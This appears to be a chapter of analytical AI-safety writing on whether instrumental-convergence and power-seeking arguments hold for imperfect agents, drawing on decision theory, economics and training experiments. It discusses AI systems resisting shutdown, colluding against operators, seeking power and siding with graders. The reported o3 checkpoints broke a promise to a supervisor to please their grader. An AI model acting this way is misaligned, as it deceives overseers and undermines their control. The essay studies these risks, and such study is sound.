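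For example, suppose one action is worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent's utility function assigns 0.99 to both. The agent may then take the worse action forever. With γ = 0.99, it would lose 2 out of a possible 100, which is exactly the bound. Measured from step 10,000 onward, the loss would still be 2 out of 100, because the agent has never had a reason to change its slightly wrong goal.

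The same holds for inaccurate beliefs, whose effects we have already seen, and for too much impatience, though the losses can be large. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can have a reward of 1 at each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short-lived reward is worth 5.2 and the lasting one 4.8, so the agent takes the short-lived one. With the right discount factor, the short-lived reward is worth only 6.8 and the lasting one 93.2. That is a terrible choice, but the worst-case loss from impatience is no greater for an agent that has been running for a long time.

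So a system that optimises very well for a slightly wrong goal may be more predictable over long periods than one that has the right goal but makes tiny mistakes pursuing it. If a system has both faults, the guarantee again weakens with time, because the tiny mistakes alone are enough to undermine it.

### Whether even a perfect agent must keep its goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that goal preservation fails for perfect agents. They distinguish choosing suitable means to one's ends from having good reasons for the ends themselves. The instrumental convergence thesis is about choosing means. They argue that an agent that gives up its goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because before the change it hasn't yet failed, and after the change it no longer has the goal.

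Some philosophers interpret the requirement to take the means to your ends in a way that fits this argument. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* develops the view that you should either intend the necessary means or not intend the end. Someone who intends to run a marathon but won't train can meet this requirement by starting to train or by giving up the marathon.

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic adapted its example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She starts painting on the first day but never presses the button, so she doesn't finish the wall. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing a necessary means to it.

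Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it won't have when the failure occurs. The critic replied that an agent is irrational about means if it fails to take the necessary means, not if it fails to achieve the goal, and that Marian fails to take them while she still has the goal.

Another reader, Petr, put the disagreement in terms of utility functions. Suppose an agent wants paperclips, and two actions would each produce ten of them now, but one would also make it want cakes instead. An agent that considers only the next step has no reason to prefer either action, but one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make avoids the action that would change its goal. Southan replied that the argument doesn't assume a short-sighted agent, and that it is meant to show only that dropping a goal isn't irrational, not that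 agents will do so. Southan also accepted that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons, such as being built to care about them the way people care about their deepest values.

The critics seem to be right about an agent that maximises the expected value of the whole future by its present utility function, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem settles that case. Under similar assumptions, Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires. The timing argument is more interesting as a challenge to the idea that an agent with a goal must evaluate the future in this way. If it needn't, we can't say what a perfect agent would do about its goal until we specify how it evaluates the future.

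### Small errors in the goal itself

Tětek and colleagues' reassuring result about slightly wrong goals assumes that the error is small in every situation. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what can happen if the error is rare but not necessarily small.

They suppose that developers test an agent's goal against human values and release the agent if the two nearly always agree. The agent then makes the world more and more likely to end up in the states it values most. They call its goal catastrophic if, as its optimising power increases without limit, the expected value to humans falls to the lowest possible level, wherever the agent starts and however it optimises.

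In one example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches on a railway. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 has a catastrophic goal. Cross and colleagues prove that if the world has finitely many states and humans consider none of them perfect, there is always a catastrophic goal that misjudges only one state. If humans consider some states perfect and don't value all the others equally, a catastrophic goal must misjudge every perfect state and at least one other.

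We can see how this happens by enlarging the railway to a million settings. Suppose people's values for them are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the agent agrees about all of them except one, which people value at 0 and the agent at 1. Cross and colleagues describe an optimiser that weights each state by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for the state and k is its optimising power. If all the settings start out equally likely, we get these results.

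| Optimising power k | Probability of the misjudged setting | Expected value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.30 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

For a long time the agent improves by human standards, and someone who watched it from k = 0 to k = 50 would have no reason to expect trouble. The misjudged setting becomes more likely than all the others combined at about k = 94. If the error is a million times rarer, with one misjudged setting in a trillion, this happens at about k = 223. As with self-modification, a huge improvement in accuracy delays the problem only modestly, and the order of limits matters. If the error vanishes first, optimisation is safe at any fixed power, but if optimising power becomes unlimited first, any error of this kind is fatal.

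Cross and colleagues prove a stronger result for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose a test allows a goal to differ from human values by more than a given tolerance, but only rarely. However rare the test requires these differences to be, some catastrophic goal will pass. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a spike at the point humans consider worst. The spike is so narrow that the test will almost never sample it, but it is the highest point in the agent's goal, so a powerful enough optimiser will find it. If the agent's values were within ε of human values everywhere, such a spike would be impossible, and the state the agent ranked highest would be at most 2ε worse, by human values, than the best one available.

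Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about everything humans care about but makes different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant's owners might want it to serve many meals and to satisfy its customers. An agent that wants both could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on which combinations of meals and satisfaction are possible. They prove that human value can fall to a given level in this way if and only if some possible combination has a value that low and can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another.

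These theorems show that catastrophic goals exist but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that the goal with the spike isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The objection to predicting what training will do by counting possible goals also applies here. The theorems are still a reason to test for large errors in unlikely places as well as measuring the average error. Cross and colleagues also recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best actions instead of always taking the best one.

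### Radner's nearly rational firms

Economists had studied the consequences of small errors long before this, mostly when several people or firms respond to one another. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, while an ε-equilibrium allows such gains up to ε.

In 1980, Roy Radner used ε-equilibria to study a small group of firms that compete for a known, finite number of periods. The firms would all profit from restricting output to keep prices high, but each could make more in any one period by selling extra. Perfectly rational firms can't sustain the restriction, because they reason back from the last period, as perfect players do in the prisoners' dilemma. Radner showed that if the firms are satisfied with an average profit within ε of the best they could get, they can collude for nearly the whole time, provided there are enough periods.

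Suppose two players repeat a prisoners' dilemma for 200 rounds. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players follow the strategy of cooperating until somebody betrays, then betraying in every round after that. The best response to this strategy is to cooperate until the last round and then betray, which gains 2 more than cooperating throughout, or an average of 0.01 per round. So with ε = 0.01 the players can cooperate throughout and get 3 per round, while perfect players would get 1.

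We have already seen that players with limited memory can cooperate in this game. Here their memory is unlimited, and they cooperate because they tolerate a tiny loss, ε. The argument against cooperation starts from the temptation to betray in the last round, so it fails once the players ignore that temptation. If ε goes to zero first, they betray each other in every round, however long the game is, but if the number of rounds goes to infinity first, they can cooperate for any positive ε.

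The result also depends on how we measure the loss. If ε limits the total loss instead of the average, the players need an ε of at least 2 to cooperate, however long the game is. If instead they must be nearly optimal at every stage, with the loss averaged over only the remaining rounds, then with ε = 0.01 they can cooperate until 199 rounds are left and betray each other from then on. In a game of 10,000 rounds, they can therefore cooperate in the first 9,801. Requiring near-optimal play at every stage limits the departure from perfect play, as it did for agents that modify themselves, but the departure here is still very large.

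### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, from 1989, concerns a tiny gap in what two players know about each other. Each player chooses plan A or plan B. Conditions are ordinary with probability 0.6, in which case both players get 1 if both choose A. Conditions are special with probability 0.4, in which case both get 1 if both choose B. In either case, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 2. All other payoffs are 0.

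Only the first player can see the conditions. If they are special, the first player's computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, which automatically confirms it. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when a message is lost. Each player can see how many messages their own computer has sent. When conditions are special, the computers send 100 messages on average.

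The conditions would be common knowledge if both players knew them, both knew that both knew, and so on without end. The players could then choose A in ordinary conditions and B in special ones, and get 1 every time. Rubinstein proved that with the faulty messages, perfectly rational players who choose A in ordinary conditions will choose A in all conditions, even after a thousand confirmations. They therefore get 0.6 on average.

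The proof starts with the shortest exchange and works up. If the second player has received nothing, ordinary conditions are 150 times as likely as a lost first message, so the second player chooses A. If the first player has sent one message and received no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation was lost, and the probability that it was the message is 50.25 per cent. If the message was lost, the second player will choose A, so choosing B would give the first player at most −0.51 on average, while A gives 0. The first player therefore chooses A. A second player who has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more is in the same position, and the argument continues through every possible number of messages.

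Players who tolerate a small average loss can do much better. Suppose the first player chooses B whenever conditions are special, and the second does so whenever a message arrives. Their only mistake is that the first player stays with B after getting no confirmation, when switching to A would be better. This happens 0.8 per cent of the time and loses the first player about 0.51 each time, so the average loss is about 0.004. The first player gets 0.988 on average and the second gets 0.996.

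As the messages become more reliable, the perfectly rational players still get 0.6. They can get 1 only when the chance of losing a message is exactly zero. The limit is therefore singular for them, while the more tolerant players' payoffs approach 1 smoothly. But the tolerant first player's loss is small only on average. When no confirmation comes, choosing B is a serious mistake, and a player who reconsidered at that point might not choose it.

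Two AI systems might face much the same problem in deciding whether to act together against their operators, if each would gain by resisting jointly but lose more than that by resisting alone. Perfect reasoning could then prevent them from coordinating when slightly careless reasoning would not, so a theorem about perfect agents could make the danger look smaller than it is.

### Akerlof and Yellen's unadjusted prices

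In 1985, George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed that small departures from rationality can have a large effect on an economy. They considered a change in the money supply. If every firm adjusts its wages and prices perfectly, prices change in proportion to the money supply and output stays the same. If some firms leave their wages and prices alone, output changes too, although those firms lose very little by doing so.

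In a simplified version, a firm's sales fall by about 3 per cent when it raises its price by 1 per cent. Spending and costs throughout the economy then rise by 5 per cent. Half of the firms raise their prices by 5 per cent and the other half leave theirs unchanged. Each unchanged price is now nearly 5 per cent below its most profitable level, but this reduces the firm's profit by only about 0.8 per cent. Average prices rise by 2.5 per cent while spending rises by 5 per cent, so people buy about 2.4 per cent more goods.

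The firms lose little because profit hardly changes with price near the price that maximises it. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the pricing error. But the price that is best for a firm isn't best for its customers, so even a small change in it affects them in direct proportion.

If spending and costs rise by 1 per cent instead of 5, the lost profit falls to about 0.03 per cent and the rise in output to about 0.5 per cent. Both approach zero as the change gets smaller, so unlike Radner's and Rubinstein's results, this one involves a regular limit. But the percentage rise in output is about 3 times the percentage loss of profit when the change is 5 per cent, and about 16 times when it is 1 per cent. So even if every firm is within a fraction of a per cent of its best profit, we can't conclude that output is equally close to what it would be if all the firms were perfectly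 rational.

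## Whether power for a perfect agent is power for a limited one

Resources and options help an agent only if it can find and use them. An agent that makes hardly any mistakes with the options it knows about may still be unaware of most of its options. As it discovers more of them, the positions worth seeking may change.

In *Power*, Weatherson (2024) gives the example of a locked phone. Anyone can type 220348, and if that is the passcode, the phone will open. But only someone who knows the code can unlock it deliberately. POWER measures what the best policy would achieve on average across many goals, and the best policy types the right code whether or not the agent knows it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, where they note that some policy leads each of us to choose a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that we have the power to win the lottery.

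### Options that are too hard to find

In their example, an agent goes left or right and then takes one more action, which leads to an end state. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a first end state, one to a second, and all the others to a third. There are 10^(10^10) actions, a one followed by ten billion zeros.

An agent that tries actions at random will soon know how to reach both end states on the left and the common one on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the other two. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER for limited agents, which replaces the best policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. The results below assume independent rewards between 0 and 1 and a very patient agent.

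| What the agent knows | POWER on the left | POWER on the right | Share of goals for which it goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hidden action | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| One hidden action | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Both hidden actions | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The perfect agent, in the last row, has more POWER on the right, while the limited agent, in the first row, has more on the left. Each agent also goes to that side for most goals, and the limited agent is not making a mistake, given what it knows. If we had studied only the perfect agent, we would have predicted that the limited agent would go right for most goals.

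Each discovery moves a learner down a row, so the change is sudden for a single learner but gradual when averaged over many. Suppose there are only a million actions on the right, and each learner tries them at random.

| Random tries on the right | Average POWER on the right | Share of goals for which learners go right |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 34% |
| 100,000 | 0.53 | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.68 | 52% |
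| 10,000,000 | 0.75 | 60% |

The average POWER on the right overtakes the left's 0.67 after about 881,000 tries. The first 100,000 tries show little sign of this reversal.

For any fixed number of actions, the limited agent's POWER approaches the perfect agent's as the limited agent learns, so the limit is regular. But if the number of actions grows without bound while practice stays fixed, the limited agent's POWER on the right stays at 1/2. With 10^(10^10) actions, no physical agent could search long enough for its POWER to get close to the perfect agent's.

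### Learning that is not blind

Real learners sometimes get feedback that guides their search. If a phone reveals only whether the whole six-digit code is correct, guessing it takes about 500,000 tries on average. If the phone also confirmed each correct digit, 60 tries would always be enough.

Experiments with language models show both kinds of case. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained models to search graphs. When a model never produced a correct answer, it had nothing to learn from, and none of the improved methods they tested enabled it to learn, including some that gave more frequent rewards. When they added easier problems, the model eventually solved the hard ones.

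Partial credit worked better in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used programming problems that a model had never solved. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, but it still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the problems completely. When they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the model suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all of them.

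An agent can find an option once without being able to use it reliably. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses DeepSea, a test in which an agent reaches the reward only after a long sequence of correct moves. In one of the harder versions, a learning algorithm called A2C found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate at the end of training was zero. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracks both abilities during the training of a very large language model. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early and then levelled off, while its success rate on a single attempt kept rising throughout.

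Suppose the agent in Turner and colleagues' example has discovered both hidden actions but carries them out correctly only with probability r, and otherwise ends up in the common state. POWER on the right is then 1/2 + r/4, which exceeds the 2/3 on the left only when r is above 2/3. So even if the discovery is sudden, the reversal may come later, as the agent gradually becomes more reliable.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) build such limits into a measure of human power that they want AI agents to protect and increase. Roughly, it counts the goals a person could reach, given what they know, how well they reason and how others behave. One version squares the probability of reaching each goal, so a goal the person would reach half the time counts as a quarter of a goal. If we treat each end state in our example as a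 goal, the left counts as 2 goals and the right as 1 + 2r². The right is then better only when r is above about 0.71. This threshold is slightly higher than with POWER because squaring gives unreliable options less weight.

This kind of reversal is less of a problem for the argument about shutdown. Being off has a POWER of 1/2, while staying on with k end states within reach has a POWER of k/(k + 1), which is never lower and rises each time the agent discovers another end state. Learning can therefore strengthen the case for staying on, but can't reverse it. Predictions about particular resources are less secure, because a perfect agent might prefer a warehouse of chemicals to a van, while an agent that knew no chemistry would do better with the van.

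### When power is a detour

Even a perfect agent that knows all its options may have no reason to seek POWER. In another appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to more POWER than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal for only 1/3 of goals, while the other is optimal for 2/3.

We can reproduce these numbers with three rooms, A, B and C, in which a very patient agent can settle. One door leads to A, from which the agent can go on to B and then to C. Another door leads straight to B, from which the agent can go on to C but not back to A. The agent has three rooms to choose from if it starts in A and two if it starts in B, so its POWER is 3/4 in A and 2/3 in B. But if B or C is the best room, as it is for two thirds of goals, going through A wastes a step.

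Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean of what the agent can achieve across goals, while the chance that an action is optimal is more like a median. For two-thirds of goals, going through A is slightly worse. For the other third, missing A means losing an average of 1/4 per step forever. An agent that must pick a door before learning its goal should therefore choose A, but most agents that already know their goals should not.

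The difference also matters for agents that are nearly optimal. If we scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then at γ = 0.999 the detour reduces the total by at most 0.001. An agent that tolerates a loss of that size can go through A whatever its goal is, but it can go straight to B for only about two thirds of goals. Perfect agents usually go straight to B, but we can't predict from this which door nearly optimal agents will usually take.

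Turner and colleagues point out that the problem disappears at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes. Their main theorem applies there, so the action with more options tends both to give more POWER and to be optimal for very patient agents. They think forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible, and shutdown is one such fork.

### Tarsney's version of the claim

Tarsney defends instrumental convergence without assuming that agents collect discounted rewards over time. In the model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

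Anything the agent doesn't know counts as a chance event in this model, so learning a passcode increases the agent's power. The code raises its chance of opening the phone on the first try from one in a million to certainty. This deals with the lottery-ticket problem when the agent is ignorant of facts. But the agent still chooses perfectly among its lotteries, so the model doesn't cover an agent that has all the facts and can't work out what follows from them.

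Tarsney then defines a random agent, which maximises expected utility for a goal we know almost nothing about. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaves a goal equally likely, no range of goals is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain to care which outcome occurs. A way of ranking positions is weakly instrumentally convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney tests four senses in which position A might give more power than position B.

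| Sense in which A gives more power than B | Choice of a random agent |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | More likely to be A |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and all slight variations on them | A, with probability 1 |
| The first condition holds after we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to be A |
| The second condition holds after we relabel the outcomes | More likely to be A |

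The second result holds because the agent can always improve on B's best lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. All-purpose resources such as money may give an agent this kind of power, although Tarsney admits that this involves quite a bit of idealisation. Survival fits the first sense, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing.

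The third result is weaker because extra options may be useless. Suppose B gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap outcomes 1 and 2 in A's lotteries, A offers B's lottery and another one. But any agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses B, and any agent with the opposite preference chooses A, so A and B are equally likely to be chosen despite A's extra option.

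Gallow complained that if we define power as the ability to pursue our ends without sacrifice, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that the first two results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that an agent who strictly prefers a more powerful position will make some sacrifice or take some risk to reach it.

### What the claim can't predict

Most real choices are between positions that each offer some possibilities the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no single scale of power ranking every pair of positions can predict what random agents are more likely to do.

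The proof compares two kinds of power. With four outcomes, one position lets the agent eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and the last at 0, gets an expected value of 1 by eliminating the bad outcome and 5/6 by raising a good one. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets only 1/3 by eliminating a worthless outcome but 1/2 by raising its favourite.

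If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we don't know whether it is easy to please, so we can't rank positions by power in a way that predicts which one it will choose. Tarsney's agents make no mistakes, so mistakes don't explain this limit.

### How close to absolute power must be

The difficulty disappears if one position gives the agent absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no other position can be better. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because the value of a position changes continuously with the lotteries it offers.

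This limit is approached as power increases, rather than as capability increases. Even a perfect reasoner may have rivals strong enough to stop it, so an argument from capability to near-absolute power must also assume that a very capable agent would have a good chance of overcoming everyone else.

Continuity also doesn't determine how close to absolute the power has to be. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future research, and says the most interesting ones would cover agents that have a limited chance of success and lose a lot if they fail. As a simple case, suppose there are very many possible outcomes, with utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the best is worth almost 1 and the worst almost 0. An agent can either choose among the m outcomes now available to it or seek power, which gives it its favourite of all the outcomes with probability p and its least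 favourite otherwise. It will therefore seek power if all m outcomes are worth less than p, which is true for a share p^m of goals.

| Chance of getting the favourite outcome, p | 1 present option | 10 present options | 100 present options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In each column, the share approaches 100 per cent as p approaches 1, as Tarsney's argument implies. But no value of p below 1 is high enough to make most goals favour seeking power for every number of present options. p has to be above 0.5 with one present option, 0.93 with ten, and 0.993 with a hundred. If power becomes absolute first, nearly every agent seeks it, however many options it already has, but hardly any agent takes the risk if the number of present options grows first.

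The results also depend on what happens when the agent fails. If failure led to an outcome of average value rather than the worst one, an agent with ten present options and p = 0.9 would seek power for 60 per cent of goals instead of 35.

An agent that is about to be permanently switched off is in the first column, because its present position offers only one outcome. In this model, half of all goals would lead it to gamble on power even if it were as likely to fail as to succeed. An agent with a hundred good ways to carry on would almost never accept the same gamble. So operators who threaten a capable agent with shutdown may give it a new reason to seek power.

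Tarsney expects that we can learn relatively little from the claim about power if future AI agents exist among many others of similar strength. Even the most powerful people today can't hope for near-absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. But Tarsney notes that we would have plenty to worry about if the first superintelligent agent had even a 50 per cent chance of seeking power.

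An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each will accept any topping another suggests. Each then has absolute power over the order. But if the friends want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting a particular pizza only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power also means disempowering others, and the answer depends partly on how willing the others are to defer.

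## What trained AI systems show as they become more capable

Theorems about imperfect agents do not establish which ones developers will train. Researchers can study the sequence of improving agents directly by giving the same test to systems of different capability, or to one system at several stages of training, and checking whether a tendency grows steadily, appears suddenly or fades.

Much of this evidence concerns cheating and the pursuit of high scores rather than resisting shutdown or acquiring resources. It still bears on instrumental convergence, because a high score is useful in almost every task a system meets in training. If systems come to pursue scores for that reason, training will have produced a convergent tendency, and we don't need to assume that the systems are perfect agents to explain it.

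### Jumps in behaviour and jumps in measurement

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four environments where the stated reward differed from what the designers wanted. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the model, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more of the stated reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed at a capability threshold and the true reward fell sharply. Tests on agents below such a threshold would have misled developers about agents above it.

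At about the same time, researchers noticed that language models seemed to acquire some abilities suddenly as they grew. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric might be producing these jumps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a measure such as exact match jumps while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. For example, if a model gets credit for a 20-symbol answer only when every symbol is right, and its errors are independent, then raising its accuracy on each symbol from 90% to 99% raises its chance of getting credit from about 12% to about 82%.

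| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a long answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right, a model whose accuracy on each symbol rises from 50 to 80 per cent still fails almost every time, but a rise from 90 to 99 per cent looks like a breakthrough.

This can't be the whole explanation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already looked at three tasks in which models write out their answers, and found jumps even with metrics that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds that a smooth metric, such as the Brier score, can be misleading too. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. Suppose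 each question has four options, and each is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its confidence in the first option scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75, even though neither has learned anything about the questions.

The same researchers compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that abilities appear at a tipping point, which remains under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also finds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet, still show jumps after a change of metric. So some jumps are artefacts of measurement, but probably not all of them.

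A sudden change can matter for shutdown even if it is an artefact in this sense. If an agent needs 20 correct actions in a row to disable its off switch, the right-hand column of the table gives its chance of succeeding, which is what its operators care about. The smooth column is a useful warning, provided they know which small steps to measure. We have already seen an agent's choice change suddenly while the value of its best option changed smoothly, and a change like that could stop the off switch from working even if we called it an artefact.

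Smoothness inside a network doesn't guarantee smooth behaviour either. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight language models and seven training algorithms. One component of the change in a network's parameters accounted for over 99 per cent of the gain in reasoning, and it changed linearly throughout training. Extrapolating from early training recovered more than 96 per cent of the final reasoning performance. This is encouraging for predicting performance, but a steady change in parameters could still take a system past a point where its preferred action switches.

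In an experiment with a simulated humanoid, behaviour changed in kind while the task stayed the same. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour when researchers keep adding network* reports that a team from Princeton and Warsaw trained networks of different depths to reach a goal. With 4 layers, the humanoid threw itself towards the goal. With 16 it learned to walk upright, and with 256 it vaulted over walls. Someone who had seen only the 16-layer version would not have expected a deeper one to get past a wall. This resembles the earlier point about hidden options, since a wall constrains only agents that haven't discovered how to get over it.

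### Reward-seeking during one training run

The clearest evidence about a tendency that grows with training comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* studied checkpoints, or copies of a network saved at different stages of training, from a run that produced versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained the model for capabilities and included no safety training.

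Højmark and colleagues tested whether the model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, affected its behaviour. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers will do the same thing if the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows how large the effect is.

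In one test, the model had promised its supervisor something and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With further training, the model became much more responsive to the grader, in both directions. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it thought the grader rewarded honesty. If we had tested only that case, we would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

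Two checkpoints aren't enough to establish whether the change was gradual. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations at more stages of the run, using harmless style choices such as which quotation marks to use. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little, so training didn't simply make the model more sensitive to everything it had read.

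A separate experiment compared an ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with one trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Both results could be correct if the tendency depends on how much reinforcement learning a model gets, or on which tasks it trains on. This is still a guess, but it is worth testing on models whose training researchers can control.

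Following the grader is also not the same as seeking power. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or might use it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Only the second would be goal preservation in Bostrom's sense, and their measurement deliberately covers both. The measurement shows that a general strategy can grow stronger along a real sequence of improving systems, but it remains open whether the systems adopt the strategy because they have reasoned about its usefulness.

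### Which traits training spreads

A tendency can grow without any reasoning by the system if the answers that display it happen to earn more reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, where offspring resemble their parents exactly, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

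The first experiment used a very simple learner that chose from a fixed list of answers to each prompt. The reward stayed the same while the correlation between a trait and answer quality varied. As the equation predicts, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. Later experiments tested the equation on small language models.

The equation also helps with the question of sudden change. Suppose answers with a certain trait succeed 60 per cent of the time and answers without it 50 per cent, and each round of training multiplies an answer's probability in proportion to its success. The odds of seeing the trait then grow by a factor of 1.2 every round. If the trait begins in one answer in a million, its share of answers changes as follows.

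| Rounds of training | Share of answers with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 25 | 0.01% |
| 50 | 0.9% |
| 75 | 46% |
| 100 | 98.8% |

The advantage never changes, yet a researcher who samples a hundred answers halfway through would probably find the trait once or not at all. The same history is a straight line when the odds are plotted on a logarithmic scale. So whether we call the change smooth or sudden depends partly on the scale, as Schaeffer's argument would suggest. But nearly every answer has the trait at the end, whichever scale we use.

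Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more detailed framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tests it on several models and training pipelines. Most arguments about how traits spread are still qualitative, and van der Weij and colleagues want such measurements to give researchers a shared basis for testing them.

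*Physics of RL* argues that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. An AI system can practise a trick for passing one kind of programming test only on tests of that kind, but it can practise working out what the grader wants on every task. In the paper's toy model, reward-seeking reasoning starts with a small probability, and the lower that probability is, the more diverse the training has to be for such reasoning to dominate by the end. Plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, the required diversity is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor.

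If this is right, the order of limits matters again. With a fixed variety of tasks, we can prevent reward-seeking by making its starting probability low enough. But if the variety grows without bound first, reward-seeking prevails from any starting probability above zero. Developers are presumably somewhere in between, and they would need to know both the variety of tasks and the starting probability to tell whether reward-seeking will prevail.

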